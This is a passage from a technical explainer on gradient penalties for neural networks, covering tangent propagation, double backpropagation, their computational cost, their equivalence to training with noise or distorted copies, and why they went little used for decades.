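This assumes that moving along these directions rarely changes an example's class. For MNIST digits, most of the learned tangent vectors looked like small shifts and rotations. For news articles, they corresponded to adding or removing related words.

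Rifai and colleagues also trained the same networks without the tangent penalty, so their MNIST results isolate its effect. These are the error rates on the test set:

| Labelled training digits | Without tangent penalty | With tangent penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.47% | 12.03% |
| 600 | 6.30% | 5.13% |
| 1,000 | 4.77% | 3.64% |
| 3,000 | 3.22% | 2.57% |
| Full training set | 1.04% | 0.81% |

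The networks in the last row had two hidden layers and used 15 tangent vectors per image, and the others had one hidden layer. The penalty removed between a tenth and a quarter of the errors. On the full training set this is only 23 images out of 10,000, but an improvement in all five rows is unlikely to be chance. The error rate of 0.81% was also lower than the 0.95% of a basic convolutional network, which has knowledge about images built into its architecture. These results are much better evidence for tangent propagation than the 1991 experiment with 480 digits, at least for fully connected networks that start from an auto-encoder.

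### Matching slopes that are not zero

The desired derivative kᵢ does not have to be zero. If the target function has a slope of 2 along (1, −1), setting k = 2 leaves the weights (3, 1) from the earlier example unchanged, whereas k = 0 would push them away from the correct slope. The penalty with k = 2 therefore adds information about the target function instead of pushing the network's slope in that direction towards zero.

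Mitchell and Thrun used the idea early on in *Explanation-Based Neural Network Learning for Robot Control*, and credited tangent propagation for the training procedure. Their robot had to learn how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. It already had neural networks that predicted the effects of its actions, and differentiating through them showed how the final reward depended on each earlier situation. Mitchell and Thrun used these derivatives as target slopes, giving them less weight where the predictions had been inaccurate. In a simulated navigation task, target slopes helped the robot learn from fewer attempts, though Mitchell and Thrun fitted them with a method that stores examples and interpolates between them, because it outperformed tangent propagation. They also report using tangent propagation successfully with a real robot, but give no figures.

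Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017) turned the matching of derivatives into a general method in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*. Sobolev training adds the error in the network's derivatives to the error in its values. It is named after Sobolev spaces, in which the distance between two functions depends on their derivatives as well as their values. Derivatives can provide a lot of information. For example, determining a linear function of 256 inputs requires its values at 257 suitable points, or its value and gradient at just one point.

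True derivatives are rarely available for data such as photographs, but they can be computed when the target is a neural network. Czarnecki and colleagues trained small networks to imitate larger ones that played the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. To avoid computing full Jacobians, they matched only the input gradient of a randomly weighted sum of the outputs, much as SpectReg does. On game episodes held out from training, the small networks imitated the larger ones more closely than those trained without derivatives, especially when training data were scarce. The gain on Pong was small because the player's choice of action makes no difference for most of that game.

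They also trained networks on seven standard test functions of two variables. Matching derivatives reduced the test error on six of them, often by orders of magnitude. The exception was Ackley's function, which is covered in small bumps. With few training points, the slope at any one of them is a poor guide to the overall shape, so matching derivatives can worsen the fit. With enough points, Sobolev training reduced the test error on this function too.

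In principle, a network can meet all these requirements at once. *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) proves that a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network can be trained to fit any given values and directional derivatives if the training inputs are far enough apart. The theorem covers only the training points, so it does not guarantee good behaviour between them, where the problems with Ackley's function arose.

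Derivative matching is also common in physics-informed neural networks, which are trained to satisfy a differential equation and so need derivatives with respect to their inputs. Chickering (2024), in *A Quasilinear Algorithm for Computing Higher-Order Derivatives of Deep Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, extended the forward pass of tangent propagation to compute second, third and higher derivatives together. This made it practical to train on equations whose solutions require more derivatives than repeated backpropagation could compute in a reasonable time. For small numbers of derivatives, though, his version was slower than the heavily optimised standard software.

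## What does the second derivative cost to compute?

A training step with double backpropagation needs about twice as many matrix multiplications as an ordinary one. In measurements, it takes about 2.5 to 4 times as long, and it also needs more memory. A network has far too many second derivatives to compute one by one. The extra computation stays modest because training needs only one combination of them, which two extra passes through the network compute directly.

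### A product instead of a matrix

Let g be the input gradient ∇ₓL. To find the derivative of the penalty ½‖g‖² with respect to one weight, we multiply each component of g by the rate at which it changes with that weight, and add up the results. These rates are the mixed second derivatives. If the matrix M has one row per weight and one column per input component, the weight gradient of the penalty is

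∇_w ½‖g‖² = M g

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and a network with a million weights, M has about 150 billion entries, and every training image has its own M. The product M g has only a million entries.

M is part of the Hessian of the loss, the matrix of all its second derivatives with respect to the inputs and weights. This matrix has a block for pairs of inputs, a block for pairs of weights and two mixed blocks, one of which is M. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector with g in the input positions and zeros in the weight positions gives M g in the weight positions. The training step therefore needs part of a Hessian-vector product.

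In the one-weight network with x = 1, t = 1 and w = 2, the Hessian has rows (4, 3) and (3, 1), and the input gradient is 2. Multiplying the Hessian by (2, 0) gives (8, 6). The 6 is the weight gradient of the penalty, as in the earlier calculation, and training does not use the 8.

We can estimate such a product without the matrix, because it is the rate at which a gradient changes along a direction. We move the input a short way along g and see how much the loss's weight gradient changes:

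M g ≈ (∇_w L(x + hg, w) − ∇_w L(x, w)) / h

In the example, the weight gradient of the loss is (wx − t)x, which equals 1. Moving x from 1 to 1 + 2h changes the gradient to (1 + 4h)(1 + 2h), an increase of 6h + 8h². Dividing this increase by h gives 6 + 8h, which approaches 6 as h approaches 0.

### Pearlmutter's exact version

This estimate has a numerical weakness, which *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* (Pearlmutter, 1993) explained for the corresponding formula in the weights. The step h has to be small for the formula to be accurate. But with a small h, the computer adds tiny numbers to large ones and then subtracts two nearly identical vectors, and it loses digits both times. 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 1 are about 0.00000012 apart. With h = 0.0000001, the weight gradient in the example should change by 0.0000006, only five times this gap, so the estimate would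 have one reliable digit at best.

Pearlmutter's solution was to take the limit on paper, before writing the program. For a direction v in the space of weights, he defined the operator

R{f(w)} = ∂f(w + rv)/∂r at r = 0

R{f} is the rate at which f changes as the weights w start to move along v. Applying R to the weight gradient gives exactly the Hessian times v. R follows the usual sum, product and chain rules of differentiation, and R{w} = v.

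These rules turn a program for the gradient into a program for the Hessian-vector product, one line at a time. Each line that computes a value gets a companion line that computes its rate of change. Suppose a unit has weighted sum z, activation function σ and output y. The line y = σ(z) gets the companion

R{y} = σ′(z) R{z}

In the backward pass, the line ∂L/∂z = σ′(z) ∂L/∂y gets the companion

R{∂L/∂z} = σ′(z) R{∂L/∂y} + σ″(z) R{z} ∂L/∂y

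The last term contains the second derivative of the activation function, which double backpropagation also needs. The companion lines take about as much computation as the gradient. The time and memory grow in proportion to the number of weights, n, whereas just storing the Hessian requires n² numbers.

Paul Werbos had already derived the same algorithm in 1988, using a method closer to Drucker and Le Cun's. He multiplied the gradient by v to get a single number and backpropagated from that. Møller also found the algorithm independently and presented it in *Exact Calculation of the Product of the Hessian Matrix*.

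### J-prop: moving the input instead of the weights

Flake and Pearlmutter built J-prop by applying the operator to the input. The input moves along v while the weights stay fixed, so R{x} = v and R{w} = 0. J-prop computes the weight gradient of either of two penalties on the Jacobian J:

½‖Jᵀu − a‖² or ½‖Jv − b‖²

In the first penalty, the user chooses u and a. The vector Jᵀu is the input gradient of a weighted sum of the outputs, with u as the weights. The algorithm has five steps:

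1. A forward pass computes the outputs at x.
2. A backward pass starts from u at the outputs and arrives at the input as Jᵀu.
3. The direction v is set to Jᵀu − a.
4. A second forward pass carries v through the companion lines, from the input to the outputs.
5. A second backward pass runs the companion lines of step 2. The rates of change of the weight derivatives are the weight gradient of the penalty.

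For the second penalty, the user chooses v and b. The companion forward pass then comes right after step 1, because it computes Jv, which is needed to set u = Jv − b.

Tangent propagation is the second penalty, with a tangent vector as v and the desired slope as b. Double backpropagation is the first penalty, with a = 0 and the output error as u, but it requires a change to step 5. Flake and Pearlmutter start that step with zero as the rate of change of u, which is correct when u is constant, but the output error changes when the input moves. For squared error, step 5 has to start from R{y}, the rate of change of the outputs. In the one-weight example, starting from R{y} = 4 gives the correct answer, 6, while starting from zero gives 2.

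The squaring network from the section on double backpropagation illustrates the whole procedure. Its output is b(ax)², where x, a and b are all 1, and its target is 0. Its input gradient is 2, so v = 2.

| Quantity | Value | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| Input x | 1 | 2 |
| Weighted sum s = ax | 1 | 2 |
| Activation q = s² | 1 | 4 |
| Error, bq − 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Derivative of the loss with respect to q | 1 | 4 |
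| Derivative with respect to s | 2 | 12 |
| Derivative with respect to a | 2 | 16 |

The last rate, 16, is the penalty's derivative with respect to a, as before. The program only kept two numbers for every quantity instead of one, without computing a separate second derivative for each pair of variables.

The companion passes take nearly the same time as the ordinary ones, so J-prop's computing time is a constant multiple of that for an ordinary gradient, however many weights the network has. Flake and Pearlmutter also used J-prop to train a network with ten hidden units only on the slopes of an unknown curve at 100 points. The network learned the slopes very accurately but not the curve, since slopes don't determine its height.

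### Counting operations layer by layer

Etmann calculated the multiple for a network with L layers by counting linear operations. Each operation multiplies a vector by one layer's weight matrix or its transpose, or does the equivalent for a convolution. These operations take most of the time in most networks, especially convolutional ones. The table below gives his totals, with the third column covering penalties on some other input gradient, such as that of a single output.

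| Pass | Ordinary training | Double backpropagation | Other input-gradient penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | L | L | L |
| Backward from the loss | L − 1 | L | L − 1 |
| Backward from the penalised output | – | – | L |
| Second backpropagation, through the backward pass | – | L | L |
| Second backpropagation, through the forward pass | – | L − 1 | L − 1 |
| Total | 2L − 1 | 4L − 1 | 5L − 2 |
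| Total for L = 10 | 19 | 39 | 48 |

Some passes need one fewer operation because they can stop at the first layer's weights instead of continuing to the input. With ten layers, double backpropagation takes 2.05 times as many operations as ordinary training, and the other penalties take 2.53 times as many.

The other penalties need L − 1 extra operations because the loss has its own backward pass. A program can avoid these by adding the loss's derivatives at the outputs in the final pass. Because that pass is linear in the derivatives added there, this one pass produces the weight gradients of both the loss and the penalty, and the total falls to 4L − 1.

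Etmann's counts leave out the products that form the weight gradients. Ordinary training needs one such product per layer, while double backpropagation needs two because it uses each layer's weights twice. For a fully connected layer, each product takes about as much work as a linear operation. Including them gives 29 operations for ordinary training with ten layers and 59 for double backpropagation, so the ratio is still about 2.

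The counts also exclude the time spent on activation functions and on moving data in and out of memory. They are based on networks in which each activation function acts on one unit at a time. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are different because their attention layers combine information from different parts of the input using a softmax, which depends on many values at once. The factor of 2 is therefore only a rough guide for transformers.

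### Why penalising every output costs so much more

A penalty on the whole Jacobian needs a separate backward pass and a second backpropagation for each of the C outputs, which together take 3L − 1 operations per output. With one shared forward pass, the total is L + C(3L − 1). For a network with ten layers, this is 300 operations with ten outputs and 29,010 with 1,000 outputs, not counting the gradient of the ordinary loss.

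For ReLU networks, Etmann found a way to save almost a third of the operations. The last part of the second backpropagation goes back through the forward pass and normally has to run once per output. With ReLU there is no second-derivative term, so this part only multiplies its starting values by fixed numbers. A program can therefore add up the starting values for all outputs and run this part once on the sum. The total falls to 2L − 1 + 2CL operations, which is 219 for ten outputs and 20,019 for 1,000. The method takes about as much memory as double backpropagation for a single output.

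If the penalty applies to the logits of a ReLU network, the last pass is unnecessary because its starting values are zero. Within a region where the same units stay active, the logits' slopes depend on the weights but not on the biases, so the penalty has no effect on the biases during training. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) notes that when a ReLU network takes its input from another network, the encoder, a penalty on the first network's slopes with respect to that input provides no gradient for training the encoder.

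The SpectReg method of Varga and colleagues avoids a separate backward pass for each output by taking the gradient of one randomly weighted sum of the outputs. *ROAD* (2026), a method for training image generators, uses P such sums per image, which takes P backward passes. The program has to square each sum's gradient before averaging, because the gradients would otherwise partly cancel. The noise in the estimate averages out over the images in a batch as well as over the sums, so a small P may be enough.

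### How long does a training step take in practice?

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) timed the penalty while training Swin-B, a modern image transformer, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They penalized the L1 norm of the loss's input gradient, which requires the same passes as the squared L2 norm. They compared this with adversarial training, which perturbs every image with three steps of gradient ascent before the weights change. Every method ran on the same eight V100 graphics processors, without the lower-precision arithmetic that often speeds up training.

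| Training | Passes through the network | Seconds per batch | Relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.749 | 1.00 |
| With the gradient penalty | 5 | 1.848 | 2.47 |
| Three-step adversarial | 8 | 2.943 | 3.93 |

The paper's own pass counts predict ratios of 2.5 for the penalty and 4 for adversarial training, very close to the measured ones. Etmann's count would have predicted about 2 for the penalty. Noise cannot explain the gap between that prediction and the measured ratio, because the times are averages over three runs that differed by about 1% at most. Training with the penalty took 63% as long as adversarial training and produced a model that was nearly as robust.

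Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) reported a larger slowdown in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*. Training a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on an A100 GPU took about four times as long with double backpropagation's penalty as without it.

Software may explain part of the difference. A 2024 benchmark from ICLR Blogposts, a series attached to a machine-learning conference, timed Hessian-vector products for a convolutional network, a vision transformer and the language model BERT. With JAX, a library that compiled the whole computation before running it, a product took two to three times as long as a gradient. With PyTorch, where compilation did not work for some of the necessary functions, a product took four to five times as long as a gradient for the two transformers. The benchmark used the Hessian with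 respect to the weights rather than the mixed block, but the passes are similar. The theoretical multiple therefore looks attainable, although a particular program may take about twice as long.

### Memory

Memory can be a tighter limit than time, because a GPU that runs out of memory cannot run the step at all. Ordinary training stores the values from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. Double backpropagation must also store the values from the first backward pass, because the second backward pass uses them.

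Carrying derivatives forward, as in tangent propagation, also takes more memory. *OMP* (2025), a paper on training control policies, calculates that the activation memory doubles, because the backward pass needs both the activations of each layer and their rates of change. If the activations already fill the GPU's memory, the designer has to halve the batch or train on shorter sequences.

The ICLR benchmark found that a Hessian-vector product took two to three times as much memory as a gradient. It compared three ways to compute the product:

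- Forward-over-reverse carries rates of change through a gradient computation, as Pearlmutter's algorithm and J-prop do.
- Reverse-over-forward computes a directional derivative first and then backpropagates through it, as in tangent propagation.
- Reverse-over-reverse backpropagates through a backward pass, as in double backpropagation.

In JAX without compilation, reverse-over-reverse used the most memory, as expected from theory. With compilation, all three methods used the same amount, because the compiler reused memory more efficiently. Reverse-over-reverse was still slightly slower than the other two.

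Attention layers can need much more memory and time. *GradMem* stores a text in a model's memory by gradient descent, so it has to backpropagate through those gradient steps and hence through the backward pass of attention. *GradMem* (2026) reports that this took about 60 GB and 1,000 milliseconds on sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). A more efficient implementation of the second backward pass reduced this to about 30 GB and 600 milliseconds.

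### Avoiding the second backpropagation with finite differences

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, considered double backpropagation too slow for large networks and went back to finite differences. Their training step works as follows:

1. Compute the input gradient g with one forward and one backward pass.
2. Divide g by its L2 norm to get a direction d of length 1. If g is zero, set d to zero.
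3. From here on, treat d as a constant, so that the program does not backpropagate through steps 1 and 2.
4. Compute the loss at the shifted input x + hd. Finlay and Oberman used h = 0.01.
5. Use ((L(x + hd) − L(x))/h)² as the penalty, add it to the loss with weight λ, and backpropagate as usual.

Dividing the change in the loss by h approximates the slope along d. The loss rises fastest in this direction, so the slope is the norm of g. The square of this norm is Drucker and Le Cun's penalty.

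Although d depends on the weights, treating it as a constant loses no part of the derivative in the limit of small h. Since d is the direction of steepest slope, turning it slightly does not change the slope to first order.

In the one-weight example, g = 2 and d = 1. The loss at 1 + h is ½(1 + 2h)², so the estimated slope is 2 + 2h. Half the squared slope has the weight gradient

(2 + 2h)(3 + 2h)

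The first factor estimates the input gradient, 2, and the second estimates the mixed derivative, 3. With h = 0.01 the product is about 6.10, and it approaches 6 as h shrinks. Finlay and Oberman did not want h to be as small as possible, because comparing two points a distance h apart also discourages the loss from curving upward between them. An exact gradient penalty does not do this directly.

The method can also approximate the L1 norm. Each component of d is then the sign of the corresponding component of g, divided by √N, where N is the number of input components. If g = (3, −4), the slope along d is 7/√2, and its square is 24.5. This is the squared L1 norm, 49, divided by N = 2. Multiplying λ by N cancels the division.

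Finite differences were about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks for MNIST digits and about 50% faster on networks for CIFAR-10. Etmann's way of counting does not predict this, because both methods need two forward and two backward passes, or at least 4L − 1 linear operations. Finite differences are presumably faster because they use only ordinary passes, for which the software is highly optimised, and don't need to keep a backward pass in memory.

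Finlay and Oberman also reported total training times:

| Training | CIFAR-10, one GPU | ImageNet, four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.06 hours | 20.30 hours |
| Finite-difference penalty | 5.08 to 5.22 hours | 32.60 to 33.87 hours |
| Seven-step adversarial | 10.82 to 12.10 hours | Not run |

They describe the extra time on ImageNet as only 50%, but these figures give 61% to 67%. On CIFAR-10, training with the penalty took about 2.5 times as long as usual, even with finite differences. They did not run seven-step adversarial training on ImageNet because it would have taken too long.

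### What the software has to support

Exact double backpropagation is easy to program only if the software can differentiate its own backward pass. Automatic differentiation libraries record a program's operations as a graph, then go through the graph in reverse to compute derivatives. This backward pass can be fixed code that returns numbers in ordinary training, but for double backpropagation the library must record the operations of the backward pass too, so that it can differentiate them.

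*Chainer* (Tokui, Okuta and colleagues, 2019) describes a Python deep-learning library with this built in. Every operation, such as a matrix product or tanh, has a rule for its backward pass, and the developers had to write each rule using differentiable operations. A rule that calls an outside routine with no derivative of its own would interrupt the second backpropagation.

Double backpropagation also requires the library to track how its stored values were computed. For example, the slope of tanh is 1 − y², where y is the output, so a library can save memory by keeping y and discarding the input. Ordinary training needs only the numbers in y. In double backpropagation, if the library doesn't track that y depends on the input and, through it, on the weights, it treats the slope as a constant and leaves out the second-derivative terms without reporting an error. This is the mistake that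 gave 12 instead of 16 in the squaring network.

Keeping those connections can waste memory. Python frees an object once nothing refers to it. If an input stores its gradient, and the recorded gradient computation refers back to the input, the two keep each other in memory after the program has finished with them. Tokui and colleagues broke such cycles by separating the object that holds the data from the node that represents it in the graph. An operation also keeps no reference to the node for its own output. If that node is gone by the backward pass, Chainer creates a new one from a saved copy of the data.

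The exact method needs a differentiable backward rule for every operation in the network, so a single operation without one blocks it. Fast attention routines are a current example, and *FlashBoB* (2026) provides a hand-derived second backward pass for them. The finite-difference method avoids the problem because it needs only the ordinary backward pass.

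## Why were both methods little used for about 25 years?

In 1998, seven years after they introduced tangent propagation, Simard and colleagues acknowledged that there had been few experiments with it. Double backpropagation was also little used. When Varga and colleagues reinvented it in 2017 and then searched for predecessors, they found that many researchers had rediscovered it independently and had rarely cited one another.

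The neglect is therefore well documented, but the reasons for it are mostly inferred, since researchers seldom explain in print why they did not use a method. The best-supported reason is that training on noisy or distorted copies of the data has nearly the same effect and is much easier to program.

### Why adding noise penalises slopes

Training with noise only requires adding fresh random numbers to every input each time the network processes it. Bishop (1995) proved in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* that small noise acts like a penalty on the slopes of the network's outputs.

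Consider a network with one output f and an error e = f(x) − t on some example. The noise ξ has an independent component for each input component, with mean zero and variance σ². If the noise is small, the output changes by about

Σᵢ ξᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ ξᵢξⱼ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

We add this change to e, square the sum, halve it and average over the noise. Terms with a single ξᵢ average to zero, and so do products of two different components, while ξᵢ² averages to σ². Ignoring higher powers of the noise, the average loss is

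½e² + ½σ² Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² + ½σ² e Σᵢ ∂²f/∂xᵢ²

The middle term penalizes the squared norm of the Jacobian, with λ = ½σ². The last term multiplies the error by the curvature of the output. It would be useless as a penalty because it has no lower limit, so training could keep reducing it by bending the function more and more sharply.

Bishop's main result is that the curvature term drops out at the minimum of the total error. With plenty of data and a flexible enough network, ordinary training makes the output at each x equal to the average of the targets that occur with that x. The errors at x then average to zero, and since the curvature is the same for all of them, so does the curvature term. Noise shifts this minimum only by an amount proportional to σ². The average error is then also of order σ², which makes the curvature term of order σ⁴, small enough to ignore. (Bishop's printed curvature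 term is half as large as the one above, which makes no difference once it drops out.)

For example, let f(x) = x² and x = 1, so the output is 1 and its slope and curvature are both 2. Suppose that two training examples have this input, one with target 0 and the other with target 2. Their errors are 1 and −1. With σ = 0.1, the slope term adds 0.02 to the loss of each example, while the curvature term adds 0.01 to one and subtracts 0.01 from the other. The curvature terms cancel, so the average increase is 0.02, which equals the slope penalty.

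The formula is accurate only when the noise is small. For Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, it predicts an average increase of 0.02 in this example, and the exact value is 0.02015. With σ = 1, it predicts 2, and the exact value is 3.5.

With squared error, this penalty does not shrink as the network fits the data, unlike double backpropagation's. For a two-class classifier trained on cross-entropy, Bishop's result amounts to a penalty of p(1 − p) times the logit's squared slope, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the right class. Double backpropagation's penalty is (1 − p)² times the same squared slope. Both factors shrink as the classifier becomes confident in the right class, but at p = 0.99 the first is 0.0099 and the second only 0.0001.

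Bishop instead recommended using his result to replace noise with an explicit penalty. The penalty has an advantage because noise produces the right effect only on average. In the example with error 1, a typical noise value of 0.1 changes the loss by about 0.2 through terms that eventually average out, which is ten times the penalty of 0.02. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, chose a penalty for this reason, arguing that noise needs many passes through the data.

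They also compared the two approaches on MNIST digits, using an approximate Jacobian penalty and a network with two hidden layers of 200 units. The last column gives the average size of the smallest changes they found that made the network misclassify a digit.

| Training | Test error | Change needed to fool the network |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.6% | 0.087 |
| Noise on the input, σ = 0.1 | 1.8% | 0.095 |
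| Jacobian penalty | 2.0% | 0.102 |

Noise gave about half the gain in robustness and half the loss in accuracy. We would expect this from a weaker version of the same penalty, although three networks are not much evidence.

### Distorted copies as tangent propagation

Todd Leen extended the argument from noise to transformations such as shifts and rotations. As Leen, in *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*, showed in 1994, training on transformed copies is equivalent to adding a penalty to the original loss. Suppose that the network's error on an image is e and that distorting the image changes the output by d. The squared error on the copy is

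(e + d)² = e² + d² + 2ed

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second penalises any change in the output. The third averages to zero if the output does not change, or if the network already gives the average target for each input. This holds for distortions of any size.

If the distortion moves the input a small random amount α along a tangent vector t, d is about α J t. When α has mean zero and variance σ², the average of d² is σ²(J t)². The third term becomes negligible at the minimum, for the same reason as Bishop's curvature term. Training on slightly distorted copies therefore gives the same solution as tangent propagation with a desired slope of zero and λ = σ². Bishop's result is the special case in which the distortion moves every input component by its own random amount.

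Leen stressed that the equivalence concerns only the best weights, and that the two methods may reach them differently during training. His result is therefore compatible with the large speed-up that Simard and colleagues measured for tangent propagation on their three-plateau task. But it gave researchers who cared mainly about the final error rate much less reason to program a second set of derivatives.

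### What large distortions add

For horizontal shifts with a standard deviation of 0.1 pixels, λ = σ² is 0.01, so strong invariance requires large distortions. Simard and colleagues saw this as a weakness of training on distorted copies, but large distortions also provide the network with information that slopes do not contain.

The row of five pixels from the section on tangent propagation, with grey levels 0, 2, 6, 2, 0, illustrates this. Its tangent vector for a shift to the right was (0, −2, −4, 4, 2). A real shift of two pixels gives 0, 0, 0, 2, 6. Moving the same distance along the tangent vector gives 0, −2, −2, 10, 4, which has negative grey levels and a brighter peak than the original.

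The tangent penalty makes the output less sensitive to tiny shifts of the original image, but the network may still respond wrongly when the stroke is shifted by two pixels. Adding a shifted copy trains the network directly on that image, so the curvature of the path between the two images doesn't matter.

Distorted copies also allow transformations that have no tangent vector. For example, a program can easily add mirrored photographs to a training set, even though a photograph can't be mirrored by a small amount. And because the copies are part of the data rather than the training algorithm, other kinds of classifier can use them too, including ones without a backward pass.

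### What the inventors did instead

The Bell Labs researchers themselves came to rely on distorted training images. In 1998 Le Cun's group published results for LeNet-5, a convolutional network that recognizes digits. It had a test error of 0.95% when trained on the 60,000 MNIST images, and 0.8% when the group added 540,000 copies that were randomly shifted, scaled, squeezed and slanted. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.1 percentage points.

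Training took no longer with the copies, because the group kept the total number of image presentations the same. The network processed each of the 600,000 images about twice, instead of each original 20 times. This largely answers the objection that distorted copies waste computation, since a slightly rotated 3 adds little information, but so does showing the network the same 3 for the twentieth time.

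The group compared LeNet-5 with many other classifiers, including tangent distance, which had an error rate of 1.1%. The comparison included neither tangent propagation nor double backpropagation. The best result, 0.7%, came from boosting, a method Drucker had helped to develop for combining several networks. Boosting also needed the distorted images, because the first network made too few errors on the originals to provide training data for the others.

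Five years later, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), went further with elastic distortions, which imitate the small uncontrolled movements of a writer's hand:

1. Give every pixel a random horizontal and a random vertical displacement between −1 and 1.
2. Smooth both sets of displacements with a Gaussian blur four pixels wide, so that neighbouring pixels move together.
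3. Multiply the displacements by 34, because the smoothing has made them very small.
4. Compute the new grey levels by interpolation.

If there is no other rescaling, these settings move a typical pixel by about 1.4 pixels in each direction, which is much more than an infinitesimal change.

| Network | No distortion | Simple distortions | Elastic distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 300 hidden units (1998) | 4.7% | 3.6% | – |
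| LeNet-5 (1998) | 0.95% | 0.8% | – |
| Fully connected, 800 hidden units (2003) | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Convolutional (2003) | – | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Elastic distortions removed more than half of the fully connected network's errors. The resulting 0.7% error rate is also lower than the 0.81% that Rifai and colleagues reached in 2011 with tangent propagation on a fully connected network, though their method used no knowledge of handwriting.

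In their abstract, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt name tangent propagation among the complex methods that their convolutional network did not need. Because Simard invented tangent propagation, this is the clearest sign that practitioners had moved on. They report that momentum and weight decay, among other techniques, did not help when they tried them, but they report no trial of tangent propagation, so the paper does not show that it failed in experiments.

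### Were the methods too difficult or too slow?

Drucker and Le Cun derived their formulas by hand, and a different architecture would have needed a new derivation. This must have put people off, but it could be overcome. Pearlmutter's line-by-line recipe for second derivatives dates from 1993. Bishop also published a backpropagation algorithm for penalties on derivatives that year, and in 1995 he presented it as an efficient basis for ordinary training.

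Progress in software may even have made the methods less attractive at first, because it made ordinary training easier without removing the extra work for a gradient penalty. By 1998, Le Cun's group built networks from modules with ready-made forward and backward passes, so they could use an unusual architecture without new mathematics. For double backpropagation, someone would also have had to differentiate every module's backward pass.

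Computing time also mattered. LeNet-5 took two to three days to train on one processor, so double backpropagation, with about twice the operations, would have taken about four to six days. Training on distorted copies gave a similar kind of benefit without the extra time. But computing time cannot explain the whole period. By 2003, according to Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, hardware was about 30 times faster than in the earlier digit experiments. They used the extra speed for longer training with more distortions, and suggested that some specialised techniques had been a response to slow computers.

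Another likely reason is that many researchers lost interest in neural networks, which left fewer potential users for a neural network regulariser. The same 2003 paper describes neural networks as very popular in the early 1990s but out of favour for the previous five years. In 2000, the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted.

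ReLU weakens part of the penalty's effect, but ReLU networks became common only in the 2010s, too late to explain why both methods were little used at first. LeNet-5, for example, still used a scaled tanh.

By then the main practical obstacle was software that could not backpropagate through its own backward pass. In 2014, Gu and Rigazio wanted to penalise the Jacobian of the whole network, but judged that the derivatives would take too much computation in the standard backpropagation framework and used an approximation instead. *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (Ororbia, Kifer and Giles, 2016) also reports that earlier researchers had difficulty with these derivatives.

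In 2017, Varga and colleagues could write the entire double backpropagation penalty as one short expression in TensorFlow, and they noted that such libraries handle networks hundreds of layers deep. Chainer introduced its way of defining models in 2015, and by 2019 Tokui and colleagues described double backpropagation as a major feature of modern frameworks.

Several gradient-penalty papers appeared in 2017, which fits the software explanation. The timing also fits the simpler explanation that researchers had new problems to solve. These may have mattered just as much as better software, which made the penalty easy to try. Adversarial examples had attracted wide attention since 2013, and researchers needed a way to control the slope of the critic in generative adversarial networks. Varga and colleagues got their idea from a gradient penalty for such networks, and only later discovered that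 it went back to 1991.

### The rediscoveries

Researchers kept returning to gradient penalties during the long gap, usually in a form that avoided the second backpropagation. The contractive auto-encoder, which Rifai and colleagues introduced in 2011, did so by penalising only one layer. If a unit j has activation function σ, weighted sum zⱼ and weight vector wⱼ, its slopes with respect to the inputs are σ′(zⱼ)wⱼ. The squared norm of the layer's Jacobian is therefore

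Σⱼ σ′(zⱼ)² ‖wⱼ‖²

This is an explicit formula in the weights and activations, which ordinary backpropagation can differentiate like any other term in the loss.

Gu and Rigazio applied this penalty to every layer of a classifier and called the result a deep contractive network. By the chain rule, the network's Jacobian is the product of the layers' Jacobians, so shrinking each layer's Jacobian tends to shrink the network's. But the sum of the layer penalties can be large even when the network's overall slope is zero. Suppose the first layer multiplies a feature by 10 and the second layer ignores it. The output does not depend on the feature, yet the first layer still incurs a penalty of 100. Gu and Rigazio acknowledged that their approximation limits the network's capacity. In their four MNIST networks, it increased the change needed to fool the network by 8% to 27% and raised the ordinary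 test error in three of them.

Ororbia and colleagues penalised the input gradient of the whole network, which they called DataGrad. With the squared L2 norm this is double backpropagation, and with the L1 norm it is a close relative. They avoided second derivatives by using finite differences, with a small step φ between the original input and a shifted one. If the penalty has weight λ, the total update is

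(1 − λ/φ) × (weight gradient at the original) + (λ/φ) × (weight gradient at the shifted input)

With the L1 norm, the shifted input is an adversarial example, because every component moves by φ in the direction that raises the loss. The formula therefore describes training on a mixture of original and adversarial examples. The most accurate network trained with the L1 penalty alone used λ = 0.01 and φ = 0.1, a mixture of 90% original and 10% adversarial examples. Test accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits rose from 97.99% to 98.83%, while the L2 version reached at most 98.31%.

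A gradient penalty turned out to be nearly interchangeable with training on adversarial copies, just as it was with training on noisy or slightly rotated copies. Adversarial copies are altered in the most harmful direction, rather than in a random or chosen one.

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) mentioned double backpropagation. The paper introduced defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own output probabilities, partly to shrink the gradients that attackers use. Papernot and colleagues did not compare this method with traditional regularisers, arguing that adversarial examples are not an ordinary overfitting problem and that earlier work had found weight decay and dropout ineffective or harmful to accuracy. Neither reason applies to a penalty on the input gradient, which limits sensitivity directly.

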